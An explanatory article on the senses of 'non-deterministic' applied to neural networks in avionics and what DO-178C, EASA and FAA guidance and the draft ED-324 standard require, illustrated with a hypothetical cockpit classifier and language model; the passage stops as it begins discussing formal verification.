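# Non-determinism in neural-network avionics: what the word covers and what it means for certification

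## What people mean when they call a neural network non-deterministic

A computer program is non-deterministic if the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Before an aircraft enters service, an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must certify it, which includes accepting the evidence that its software is safe. Artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, fit this process badly. A common explanation is that they are non-deterministic.

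AFuzion, a firm that trains avionics engineers, argues on its web page *UAM Testing* that AI cannot be reconciled with safety standards, because the standards demand proof that the same inputs give the same outputs every time and AI keeps changing its responses. *Introduction of Non-Deterministic Approaches (NDA) and artificial intelligence*, an entry in a list of aviation hazards from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, also names the "non-deterministic nature of AI outputs" as a certification challenge. Aviation Today (2020) quoted Luuk van Dijk, founder of Daedalean, calling the worry "a bit of a red herring" because the system itself is perfectly reproducible. Van Dijk had a commercial interest, since Daedalean builds avionics with neural networks. But he and AFuzion may not disagree, because AFuzion's page describes a network that goes on learning in service and van Dijk was describing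 a finished system.

The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, gives two meanings of "deterministic" in its glossary. The strict meaning is the one given above. The loose meaning is conventional, logic-based software as opposed to machine learning, so a neural network is non-deterministic by definition, even if it always gives exactly the same output for the same input. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistical means, comes close to the loose meaning when it contrasts "deterministic code" with the statistical inference models of neural networks.

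### A cockpit assistant in two parts

A hypothetical assistant in a fighter's cockpit has two parts. The first is a classifier. The radar's software joins successive echoes from one object into a track, with a position, speed, height and echo strength, and the classifier labels the track as a fighter, airliner, helicopter or missile. The second part is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which answers questions the pilot asks in ordinary speech, such as which track is closest.

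People who call this assistant non-deterministic may mean different things. A pilot may have heard it word the same answer two ways. A software engineer may be unable to find the cause of a wrong label. A test engineer may not know what the classifier will do with an aircraft that was not in its training data.

Both parts are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a network multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ therefore outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. The classifier's last layer produces one score per label, and the software scales the scores so that they add up to 1, for example 0.92 for airliner, 0.05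 for fighter, and the rest spread over the other labels.

In training, developers collect many recorded tracks with the correct label on each, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step until its outputs come close to those labels. Running the trained network on an input to get an output is called inference. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes a network with frozen weights, which stay the same in operation, from online learning, in which the weights keep changing in service. The classifier in the example and the language model both have frozen weights, even though a language model can give two different answers to the same question.

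A training run usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks. This may be part of what Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) mean in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* when they call machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" (random) and classical software essentially deterministic. Their white paper comes from a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Safran and the French defence procurement agency, so the phrase has some influence in the industry. However, the aircraft carries only one of the networks that training could have produced.

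### How avionics software gets approved

Approval begins with a safety assessment of the aircraft, before anyone looks at code. Engineers work out what would happen if each function on board failed or misbehaved. The severity of the consequences sets the assurance level, the rigour that the developer has to show for that component. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels, A to E, to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. The level therefore depends on how the component is used. If a classifier only colours a symbol that the pilot checks against other sensors, a wrong label may do little harm. If the same label can trigger an evasive manoeuvre without a person checking it first, the same network needs a much higher level.

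For the software itself, the developer then uses DO-178C, the civil guidance for assuring airborne software (ED-12C in Europe). Fighters fall under a military airworthiness authority, but military programmes also use DO-178C widely. Military aviation lags behind civil aviation in adapting its rules to machine learning, according to *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023).

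Under DO-178C, developers start from requirements, written statements of what the software has to do, and refine them in layers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists four layers for level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Traceability means documented links between these layers and the tests. Every requirement leads to the code that satisfies it and to a test that checks it, and every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is extraneous and counts as a finding against the developer, even if it works.

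Suppose the cockpit has a conventional warning function required to "sound the tone if a track is closing, is within ten miles and is not friendly". An inspector can ask which lines of code implement this requirement and which tests exercise them, and the developer can identify both.

The tests come from the requirements, so they show whether the software does what it should. To check whether it also does anything else, the developer measures structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests have exercised. The least strict measure is whether every statement ran at least once. A stricter one is whether every yes-or-no decision produced both outcomes. The strictest, which DO-178C reserves for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the warning tone, four tests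 are enough: one in which all three conditions hold and the tone sounds, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails and the tone stays silent. As Dmitriev and colleagues explain, code that the requirement-based tests never reach can indicate an unintended function, or a gap in the requirements or the tests.

The amount of verification work depends on the software level. Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 verification objectives in DO-178C, and only a few of them apply at level D. The objectives for low-level requirements, for example, do not apply there.

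Developers of a classifier can write a requirement such as "label airliners correctly in 99 cases out of 100" and test it, but they cannot identify the weights that satisfy it, and they learn little from code coverage. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes a mismatch between the iterative, data-driven development of machine learning and the document-centred, stage-by-stage process that the aviation standards prescribe. This mismatch would exist even if every network always gave the same answer to the same input.

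### Repeatability, and what looks random from outside

We use "repeatability" for the strict sense of "deterministic", in which the same input in the same state gives the same output every time. The condition about state matters particularly for the language model, because its input usually includes the conversation so far. A pilot who asks it the same question twice, with another exchange in between, has given it two different inputs.

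Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007), in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, call this property ideal determinism and distinguish it from functional determinism. A system is functionally deterministic if its outputs repeat when the inputs are the same as far as an observer can measure. Their example is a drone that turns right if an obstacle lies at zero degrees or more from its heading, and left otherwise. It meets one obstacle at +0.01 degrees and the next at −0.01. An observer who can measure these angles only to within a degree sees two identical encounters and two opposite turns, and may reasonably conclude that the drone is choosing at random, even though nothing in it is random.

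In another simulation, five vehicles had to avoid one another using a popular collision-avoidance method that always produces the same manoeuvres from the same inputs. Four runs differed only by a little noise in the starting positions. The starts looked alike, but by the end the vehicles were behaving in drastically different ways.

When a pilot reports that a system "does something different every time," engineers still have to replay the exact input to find out whether the system is repeatable.

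### Different worries under one word

Suppose the classifier labels a certain airliner "fighter". Engineers replay the recorded track on the ground a thousand times and get "fighter" every time, so the error is perfectly repeatable. In conventional code, they would trace the wrong output to a faulty line, and the line to a requirement that somebody misread. In the network, they find thousands or millions of weights, each of which contributed a little to this label and a little to many others. This problem is called opacity, which means that people cannot tell from a network's weights why it gives an output, or which requirement a weight serves. The FAA's roadmap gives the example of a large network whose thousands of weights do basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements.

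People often call a neural network non-deterministic when they mean that it is opaque, although opacity involves no variation. Zietsman writes that DO-178C breaks down for "non-deterministic AI" because its behaviour cannot be traced to requirements as that of deterministic code can. He adds that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output. That claim is too strong for a frozen classifier, because a frozen model on suitable hardware may well be deterministic, according to The Air Current's glossary. Zietsman is right that sampling makes identical inputs give different outputs, but this applies to language models.

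The pilot asks the assistant which track is closest, and it answers, "Track 14, twenty-two miles." He asks again from the same starting point and gets "The closest is track 14, at twenty-two miles." The assistant's language model builds each answer one word or word fragment at a time. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every word or fragment in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.5 for "Track", 0.3 for "The" and small amounts for thousands of others. A separate step picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If that step draws at random according to the probabilities, the wording varies from one run to the next. This is called sampling randomness. It enters after the network has computed the probabilities, which were the same for the first word on both occasions. The two answers here agree in substance, but a random draw does not guarantee that.

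Numerical variation looks like a much smaller effect. The maintenance crew replaces the assistant's processor with a newer model, loads the same frozen weights and plays back the same track, and the score for "airliner" changes from 0.9173462 to 0.9173458. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs very many such additions, and compilers and processors arrange them differently. Defour, in *Determinism Is Optional, Predictability Is Not*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, warns against dismissing such effects as negligible noise, because reduced precision and a varying order of execution can sometimes change what a network does.

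Timing can also vary while the result stays exactly the same. Given the same input, a classifier might return "airliner, 0.92" after 8 milliseconds on one pass and after 14 on the next, because another program was using the memory they share. When real-time systems engineers call such a computer non-deterministic, they mean only that its timing varies. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point effects and the determinism of response times as two implementation concerns that they leave aside.

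Unpredictable generalisation is uncertainty about what a network will output on inputs absent from its training and test data. For example, a classifier might receive a radar return from a new type of drone that no one had recorded when the developers assembled the training data, and output "helicopter, 0.97". It has no label for the new type, and its scores are scaled to add up to 1 whatever the input, so a high score is no evidence that the training data contained anything similar. Replaying the return gives the same output, but the engineers had no way to predict which label would come out.

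Delseny and colleagues divide the gap between a trained network and the ideal one into three errors. Approximation error arises because even the best network of the chosen design may be unable to represent the true relation between tracks and labels. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may stop short of the best weights for the data it has. Generalisation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the tracks that exist, and the new drone exposes this error. Van Dijk's remark about the red herring is relevant here too. He said a developer has to show that the data in the lab sufficiently represent the randomness of the real world, so he accepted that there was randomness but placed it outside the aircraft.

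### Networks that learn in service

In every case so far the weights stayed fixed, but online learning changes them, and with them the function the network computes. For example, a version of the classifier might adjust its weights whenever a pilot corrects a label. On Monday it labels a recorded track "airliner". Pilots correct similar tracks all week, and on Friday it labels the same recording "tanker". Engineers can reproduce Monday's result only if somebody saved Monday's weights.

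The FAA calls a frozen network "learned" AI and one that keeps changing "learning" AI. The designer of a learned AI may collect data in service, retrain on the ground and install an update, and each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies. No one can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the FAA concludes that the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. This problem predates the current interest in neural networks. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues observed that civil certification assumes developers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. An FAA research report of April 2016 examined the same problem for adaptive software, which can change its behaviour at run time, and noted that aviation had made only limited use of it.

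Much of the confusion over the word probably also started with online learning. A 2014 National Academies report on autonomy in civil aviation repeatedly refers to "adaptive/nondeterministic" systems as one class, although its own definitions separate the two. It defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, and a nondeterministic system as one that may respond differently to identical inputs. It adds that a nondeterministic system need not be adaptive. An adaptive system need not be nondeterministic either. A classifier that learns by a fixed rule, with no random step, is repeatable in the strict sense if its current weights count as part of its state, because the same weights and the same track give the same label. But learning changes the weights, so the classifier in service would no longer be the one the authority approved.

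## What the certification texts require, and how regulators use the word

An authority approves one version of the software, and the developer argues for that version with the kind of evidence DO-178C describes. Engineers and journalists often claim that DO-178C "requires determinism". Outsiders find the claim hard to check because RTCA, the standard's American publisher, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, sell the text instead of posting it openly. Most public statements about the standard are therefore interpretations.

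The FAA's roadmap does not mention repeatability in its summary of the regulations that DO-178C serves. These regulations are performance-based, which means the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that any failure has an acceptably small effect. An assistant that worded the same correct answer in two ways could meet such a rule. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that developers usually use DO-178C to show that software complies, and that both the FAA and EASA accept this method. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, so they know the process from the applicant's side and have an interest in its outcome.

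The closest official support for the claim is the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, an undated document whose newest sources are from 2021. Congress requested the plan in 2018, and it deals mainly with air traffic systems. The FAA interprets current practice (DO-178C and its equivalent for ground systems) as requiring "verification of repeatable and deterministic results", which many AI technologies do not produce. It also finds that current practice requires complete traceability and comprehensive tests over typical input ranges, but does not address training data sets.

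Only the point about repeatable results concerns determinism in the strict sense. The frozen classifier in the cockpit assistant has no difficulty with it, since a replayed track gets the same label every time, but it does have difficulty with traceability and the range of inputs. The language model has a problem with repeatable results if a test compares its answer with one expected sentence. An engineer could instead write the expected result as a condition, for example that the answer names track 14 and gives a distance within a mile of the true one. Every acceptable wording would then pass, although one passing answer would not guarantee that the next would pass.

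### Tools, arithmetic and timing

Avionics engineers know the word "deterministic" best from a rule about tools, which are programs used on the ground, such as compilers and test generators. Qualifying a tool means collecting enough evidence about it that engineers may rely on its output without checking it. As engineers usually describe the rule, DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced in 2011, let developers qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The rule did not apply to the software on the aircraft.

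A separate document, DO-330, now covers tool qualification and requires more evidence when an undetected tool error could do more harm. EASA (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI tools in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors. In EASA's view, a tool may need no qualification if people independently verify all its output. If they rely on the output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

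This matters for neural networks because the software that trains them is a tool, and two runs of it on the same data usually produce different networks. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, developers have to qualify the training environment only if they want to claim certification credit for it. EASA prefers them to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished network. The developer of the classifier can therefore treat the training run as untrusted and verify the network it produces.

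The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes flight code or test cases for engineers. The FAA gives high priority to research on such uses, but warns that the model can generate spurious material or miss some of the criteria. Randomness would count against such a tool under the old rule, but it would count much less if engineers verified every line the tool wrote.

Engineers usually describe the rules for airborne code as limiting variation without forbidding it. Source code reviewers check that floating-point rounding errors stay within tolerance, and they examine worst-case execution time, the longest that a computation can take. If the classifier has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, it can take 8 on one pass and 14 on the next, but the engineer has to show that no pass will ever take longer than 20. That is harder on processors whose cores share memory, for which the authorities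 have separate guidance.

Under DO-178C, requirements must also be unambiguous and verifiable. "Answer the pilot helpfully" is neither, whether or not the answers vary. "Label airliners correctly in 99 cases out of 100" is verifiable once the developer has stated which tracks count and how many to test. On these readings, the claim that the standard "requires determinism" is right about tools under DO-178B. For airborne code, it loosely means that engineers must be able to predict the results well enough to check them.

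### The same word in official texts

Regulators and standards bodies use "non-determinism" in different senses. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* describes the remit of the working group that produces the European half of the machine-learning standard for aviation. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, describes what EASA expects from applicants until formal rules exist. The table compares the wording of these two documents with that of the two FAA documents.

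| Text | Wording | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCAE, working-group page | AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" | Opacity |
| FAA, research plan | "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of the algorithms | Online learning |
| FAA, roadmap, on learned AI | "fixed and deterministic algorithms" | Repeatability of a frozen network |
| FAA, roadmap, on verification | "stochastic nature of AI" | Opacity and unpredictable generalisation |
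| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 2 | behaviour of "stochastic origin" | Randomness in training |

EUROCAE does not explain its phrase, but it contrasts AI with all other avionics software. The working group's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), make it unlikely that the phrase refers to varying outputs. SAE International is an American engineering society writing the standard jointly with EUROCAE. According to the slides, a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, as engineers treat any other program. The group set out to address the fact that people cannot directly understand a learned design or trace it to functional needs.

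In the research plan, "evolving" appears directly beside "non-deterministic", and the FAA calls for a new kind of assurance to deal with the "dynamic, learning aspect" of the technology. This wording fits a network that changes in service. But the same plan reports that when the FAA and NASA consulted industry in 2020, the list of challenges had "algorithm determinism" and "algorithm evolution" as separate items, which the summary at the front of the plan merged.

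In its 2024 roadmap, by contrast, the FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI and describes the learned kind, which includes frozen networks, as fixed and deterministic algorithms. In the slide presentation *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientific adviser on AI, writes that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms".

That statement is right about the classifier, but the assistant's language model does not fit the division well. Its weights are frozen, so it is learned AI, but it samples its words at random. The term "learned" therefore does not imply that the complete assistant is repeatable.

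Later in the roadmap, the FAA wants formal methods and testing tools that suit the "stochastic nature of AI", with no exception for learned AI. The surrounding passage discusses weights that reviewers cannot interpret and faults that the developer may be unable to identify in advance, so the FAA is probably worried about opacity and unpredictable generalisation. EASA's phrase is more exact because it attributes the randomness to training, where the behaviour originates.

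Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and write that the outputs of machine-learning systems are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are statistically consistent with the training data. The first claim is fair for a frozen classifier, but the second holds only for inputs that resemble the training data, and a radar return from a new type of drone does not. Their paper also lists behaviour outside the training distribution among the problems for certification.

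### What takes the place of the trace from requirement to code

The classifier's program is a short set of loops that multiply and add, with a large table of weights. A developer can write low-level requirements for it, such as "multiply the 128 inputs of layer 3 by the weights in its table, add the products and replace negative sums with zero", and can trace every line of code to one of them. The FAA calls the implementation of a trained model "entirely traditional" for this reason.

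Traceability is lost one level higher, between the requirement "label airliners correctly in 99 cases out of 100" and the table of weights. In conventional development, a designer derives the lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain the step. According to the FAA, a designer cannot do this with a learned network, because the network is itself the lower-level requirement. Conventional methods can still trace the code back to the description of the network, but nobody can show by argument that this description meets the requirement above it.

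Structural coverage fails at the same point, because every input to a neural network exercises every unit to some degree. A single test can therefore yield 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Engineers who replayed one airliner track could reach full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the classifier handles helicopters.

EASA uses learning assurance to address the lost traceability between requirements and code. This means the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, also requires sufficient generalisation and robustness. The developer therefore argues from the data, the training and the measured performance, instead of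 tracing each requirement to its lines of code as in conventional software.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that goes down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests of the code, the software and the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data management, training and validation, which makes the diagram a W. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard also uses a W, with one V for the machine-learning work and a connected V for building the trained model into conventional hardware and software.

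For the classifier, the work would go roughly as follows. Engineers use the system requirements to define what the classifier must achieve and its operational design domain. This domain is the stated range of conditions in which the classifier is meant to work, such as certain aircraft types, distances, heights and kinds of weather. They then collect recorded tracks that cover the domain, check the labels, and divide the tracks into sets for training, tuning and a final test. After training, they measure the classifier's performance on the test tracks, which the training algorithm has never used. If it passes, they freeze it and write the airborne version under DO-178C. They then check that this version behaves like the trained one and test it within the complete cockpit system.

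Some traceability remains, because EASA expects developers to document how each version of a model was produced, from the collection of raw data to the final training run. If the classifier labels an airliner "fighter", an engineer still cannot find the responsible weight, but can find out which airliner tracks were in the training data, who labelled them, and whether tracks of that type were missing. EASA also expects developers to make the system explainable enough for engineers and certifiers to debug and justify its behaviour, and for pilots to use its output. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, the developer has to add other safety measures.

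Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several numbered objectives in EASA's guidance, two of which match worries that people often call non-determinism. Objective LM-04 is about unpredictable generalisation. It requires the developer to supply quantifiable bounds on how much worse the classifier might do on the tracks it will meet in service than it did in testing, and to state the confidence in those bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to support the bounds with tests on varied and difficult data and with theoretical analysis. EASA has commissioned research into how to do this in practice.

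Objective LM-06 covers the move from training to the aircraft, where numerical variation arises. Developers train the network on large computers and then convert it for a small avionics processor, perhaps by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The objective requires them to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. They can meet it even if scores differ in the seventh decimal place, as long as the labels remain good enough.

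Approval also depends on the hardware and software platform. In the earlier example, a maintenance crew replaced the assistant's processor and the airliner score shifted slightly. The certification evidence from the old processor would not automatically apply to the new one, so the developer would have to analyse the impact of the change and determine which objectives to demonstrate again. The draft standard also requires developers to compare the implemented model with the trained one after integration into the surrounding system or software, because testing the pieces separately cannot show that the two match.

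In addition to these objectives, EASA limits the risk it will accept. In guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it initially excludes applications with machine-learning items at assurance levels A or B, and accepts only those trained offline by supervised learning, meaning on examples labeled with the correct answer. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

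### The FAA's objection to the draft standard

The draft standard is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. FAA staff helped write it, but the agency is concerned that it emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report this concern, drawing on the agency's technical meetings with industry.

In those meetings the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants would write requirements on each of them for their own system and then supply evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements:

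- Precision is how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data used to build it.
- Behaviour covers the intended outputs, for inputs inside the operational design domain, and the unintended ones, for inputs outside it.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
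- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness means that the modelling data cover the whole domain of valid inputs.

The list does not include repeatability, so a classifier could give identical labels on every replay and still fail on all six characteristics. Most of the six concern unpredictable generalisation. Sensitivity is relevant to systems that look random from outside, such as the drone that turned left or right depending on a hundredth of a degree. To test the classifier's sensitivity, an engineer would shift the recorded speed or echo strength by about the radar's measurement error and count how often the label changed.

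There is a good argument for the FAA's position. Training is random, so the same careful process can produce a good network on one run and a slightly worse one on the next. Evidence about the process applies equally to both, although only one is installed in the aircraft. This matters less in conventional development, because a reviewer can read the code. Otherwise the same objection would apply to DO-178C, which is itself a process standard. The FAA used it as the example of a process-based method in its research plan.

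On the other side, no test of a finished network can cover every input, and test results are only as good as the choice and labelling of the test tracks, which are matters of process. Data completeness, which is on the FAA's own list, is also a property of the data and not of the deployed model. The working group also does not accept that it has neglected performance. Its August 2025 slides describe the standard as performance-based and equate machine-learning safety with performance at stated thresholds. The dispute seems to be about emphasis, and about which evidence should be decisive when a well-documented process has produced a model with mediocre test results.

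The Overarching Properties, which the FAA developed with NASA and industry, are a broader alternative to process standards. The applicant argues directly for three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is the desired behaviour, correctness means that the implementation matches the definition, and innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm. For conventional code, structural coverage helps establish something like innocuity by exposing code that no requirement calls for. It reveals very little about a neural network, so it is unsurprising that the FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

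EASA had different concerns about the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wanted the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, follow machine-learning components from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. It also worried that the standard would arrive too late for EASA's rulemaking.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The working group has existed since 2019, and its standard is late. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to the group's slides. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from 1 August until mid-September. The group planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but in June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target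 date of 31 December 2026. There is no sign of a published version, so the classifier's developers could consult the draft but not cite a finished standard.

The first issue will also be narrow, covering only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to assurance level C. The working group explicitly rules out using the standard if the safety assessment gives a higher level. The classifier would qualify if it only coloured a symbol that the pilot checks, but probably not if its label could trigger an evasive manoeuvre. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

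The language model does not fit easily into a standard for supervised learning, whatever the assurance level. Developers normally train such models to predict the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text, and often adjust them afterwards by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. The group intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. A developer who switched off the model's random choice of words would therefore still have no standard to follow.

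EASA is preparing binding rules for civil aviation that depend on how an AI system is classified by its relation to the human user. This classification is separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it cooperates with a person and may make automatic decisions under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. An assistant that only answers the pilot's questions would be Level 1, even if a wrong answer could have serious consequences.

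EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. Fighters come under military authorities, so these rules would not bind the example assistant directly, although military programmes might borrow from them as they have borrowed DO-178C.

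The Concept Paper now covers more than the rules do. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03, the last issue planned under its current roadmap, and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works by explicit logic and stored knowledge), and Level 3 systems that may run with the human user far away or absent. The programme of EASA's AI conference that September still listed large language models as a research topic. In Issue 2, EASA had put them in a category called hybrid AI, which it left for later issues.

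Neither the FAA nor EASA yet offers a way to certify networks that learn in service. The working group excluded online learning from its first issue to limit risk, and EASA's early guidance accepted only offline training. The FAA gave learning AI a lower priority in 2024 and expected its safety assurance to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It is concerned that such a system may learn inaccurate or unrepresentative information in operation and perform worse than the version that passed its tests. The FAA suggests that these systems may need new regulations, under which it might require active monitoring of their performance or certify them repeatedly.

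## What mathematics and formal proof show about a frozen network

### A network small enough to compute by hand

In mathematical notation, the inference of the cockpit assistant's classifier is

y = f(x; w)

where x is the list of numbers that describe a track, w is the table of weights and y is the list of scores. Once the developer freezes the weights, w is a constant, and f gives exactly one y for each x, just as "multiply by 1.852" gives exactly one number of kilometres for each number of nautical miles. The formula contains no random number and no memory of earlier tracks. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, call such models deterministic in this sense. The same is true of the network inside the language model, because the random choice of words happens outside f.

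A network with three units is enough to check this by hand. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use one as their running example. It has one input x, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output y. The hidden units replace negative sums with zero. Engineers call such a unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The constants b are all zero, so the whole network is:

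h₁ = ReLU(1 · x)
h₂ = ReLU(−1 · x)
y = 1 · h₁ + 1 · h₂

Let x be the bearing of a track in degrees from the aircraft's nose, positive to the right and negative to the left. For a track 20 degrees to the right, h₁ is 20, h₂ is ReLU(−20) = 0, and y is 20. For a track 20 degrees to the left, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 20, and y is also 20. The network computes how far off the nose a track lies, whichever side it is on, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true for the inputs between 0 and 1 that they go on to test, but not for negative ones.)

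The classifier has many more units, but each does the same kind of arithmetic, so it is just as repeatable, apart from small rounding differences between processors.

### One test that covers all the code

If training had left the weight between h₂ and the output at 3 instead of 1, the network would still be correct for tracks on the right. But it would report a track 20 degrees to the left as 60 degrees off the nose, and it would make the same error every time it received that input.

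The program that runs the network loops over the units, doing the same arithmetic for each and replacing the sum with zero if it is negative. Suppose a test places the track 20 degrees to the right. The first hidden unit's sum is 20 and the second's is −20, so this single test runs every statement and produces both outcomes of the decision about whether the sum is negative. Because that decision contains only one condition, the test also achieves modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest measure. The test does not reveal the wrong weight, because that weight is multiplied by zero and the output is 20, which is correct.

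According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the coverage measures fail here because they suit programs whose behaviour depends on which branches run, whereas a network's behaviour depends on the numbers in its weight table. DO-178C has a category for such numbers, the parameter data item, which is a file such as a configuration table that changes what the software does without changing its code. However, the standard requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. This is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

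In the hand-computed network, an engineer can still say what each weight is for. The −1 and the 1 that follows it, for example, deal with tracks on the left. But the weights on the right-hand path could be 2 and 0.5, or 4 and 0.25, instead of 1 and 1, and y would be the same for every input. A single weight therefore has meaning only in combination with others. Durand and colleagues point out that anyone tracing a trained weight to a requirement would first have to map the training data to that requirement.

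A repeatable error also affects the whole fleet. Every aircraft carries the same weights, so every aircraft would triple the angle of tracks on the left from its first flight. A worn sensor usually fails on one aircraft at a time, and a second sensor on that aircraft can expose the fault, but a second computer running the same network would make the same error as the first. Repeatability does help with the repair, because an engineer with one recording of the error can reproduce it on the ground and check that a new version has removed it.

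### Training runs that start from different random numbers

Training, unlike inference, involves chance. The starting weights come from a pseudo-random number generator, which uses a starting number called the seed to produce a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. A different seed therefore often gives a different network.

The three-unit network shows how this can happen. Suppose developers train it on tracks from both sides, each labelled with the correct angle, and start both output weights at 1. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that reduces the error. One seed starts the hidden weights at 0.5 and −0.5, so h₁ responds to tracks on the right and h₂ to tracks on the left. Training then raises both responses until the angles are correct.

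Another seed starts the hidden weights at 0.5 and 0.3. Both units then output zero for every track on the left, even after a small change to the weights, so the algorithm has no information about which way to adjust them. Training ends with a network that is exact on the right and gives 0 degrees, dead ahead, for everything on the left. The algorithm has stopped at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. This is an example of the optimisation error that Delseny and colleagues describe. Larger networks have more units than they need, so different seeds usually give networks with similar overall scores that disagree about some individual inputs.

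The developer installs only one of these networks. Its weights, like code, are then subject to configuration control, the ordinary aviation practice of recording exactly which version is in use and allowing only documented changes. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* that any change after the freeze reopens the entire qualification process.

Durand and colleagues recommend recording everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the starting weights, the seeds, and the hardware and software versions. For certification, however, they argue that the finished model and a certification dataset are enough. A separate quality team would keep that dataset from the developers. The same training data could produce many different models, and on this view it does not matter which one the developer picked, as long as it passes.

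Developers should still account for the randomness of training. If a team trains fifty networks and installs the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, so the team needs to measure the chosen network again on data that played no part in the choice. Retraining also changes the network. If the developers add recordings of a new drone and train the classifier again, the new network may label some airliners differently, although nobody changed the airliner data. Test results and proofs for the old network therefore do not carry over to the new one.

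### How a proof can cover every input

A test tries one input at a time, while formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The property consists of an input range and a condition on the outputs. For the small network, an engineer might require that y be at most 90 whenever x is between −90 and 90.

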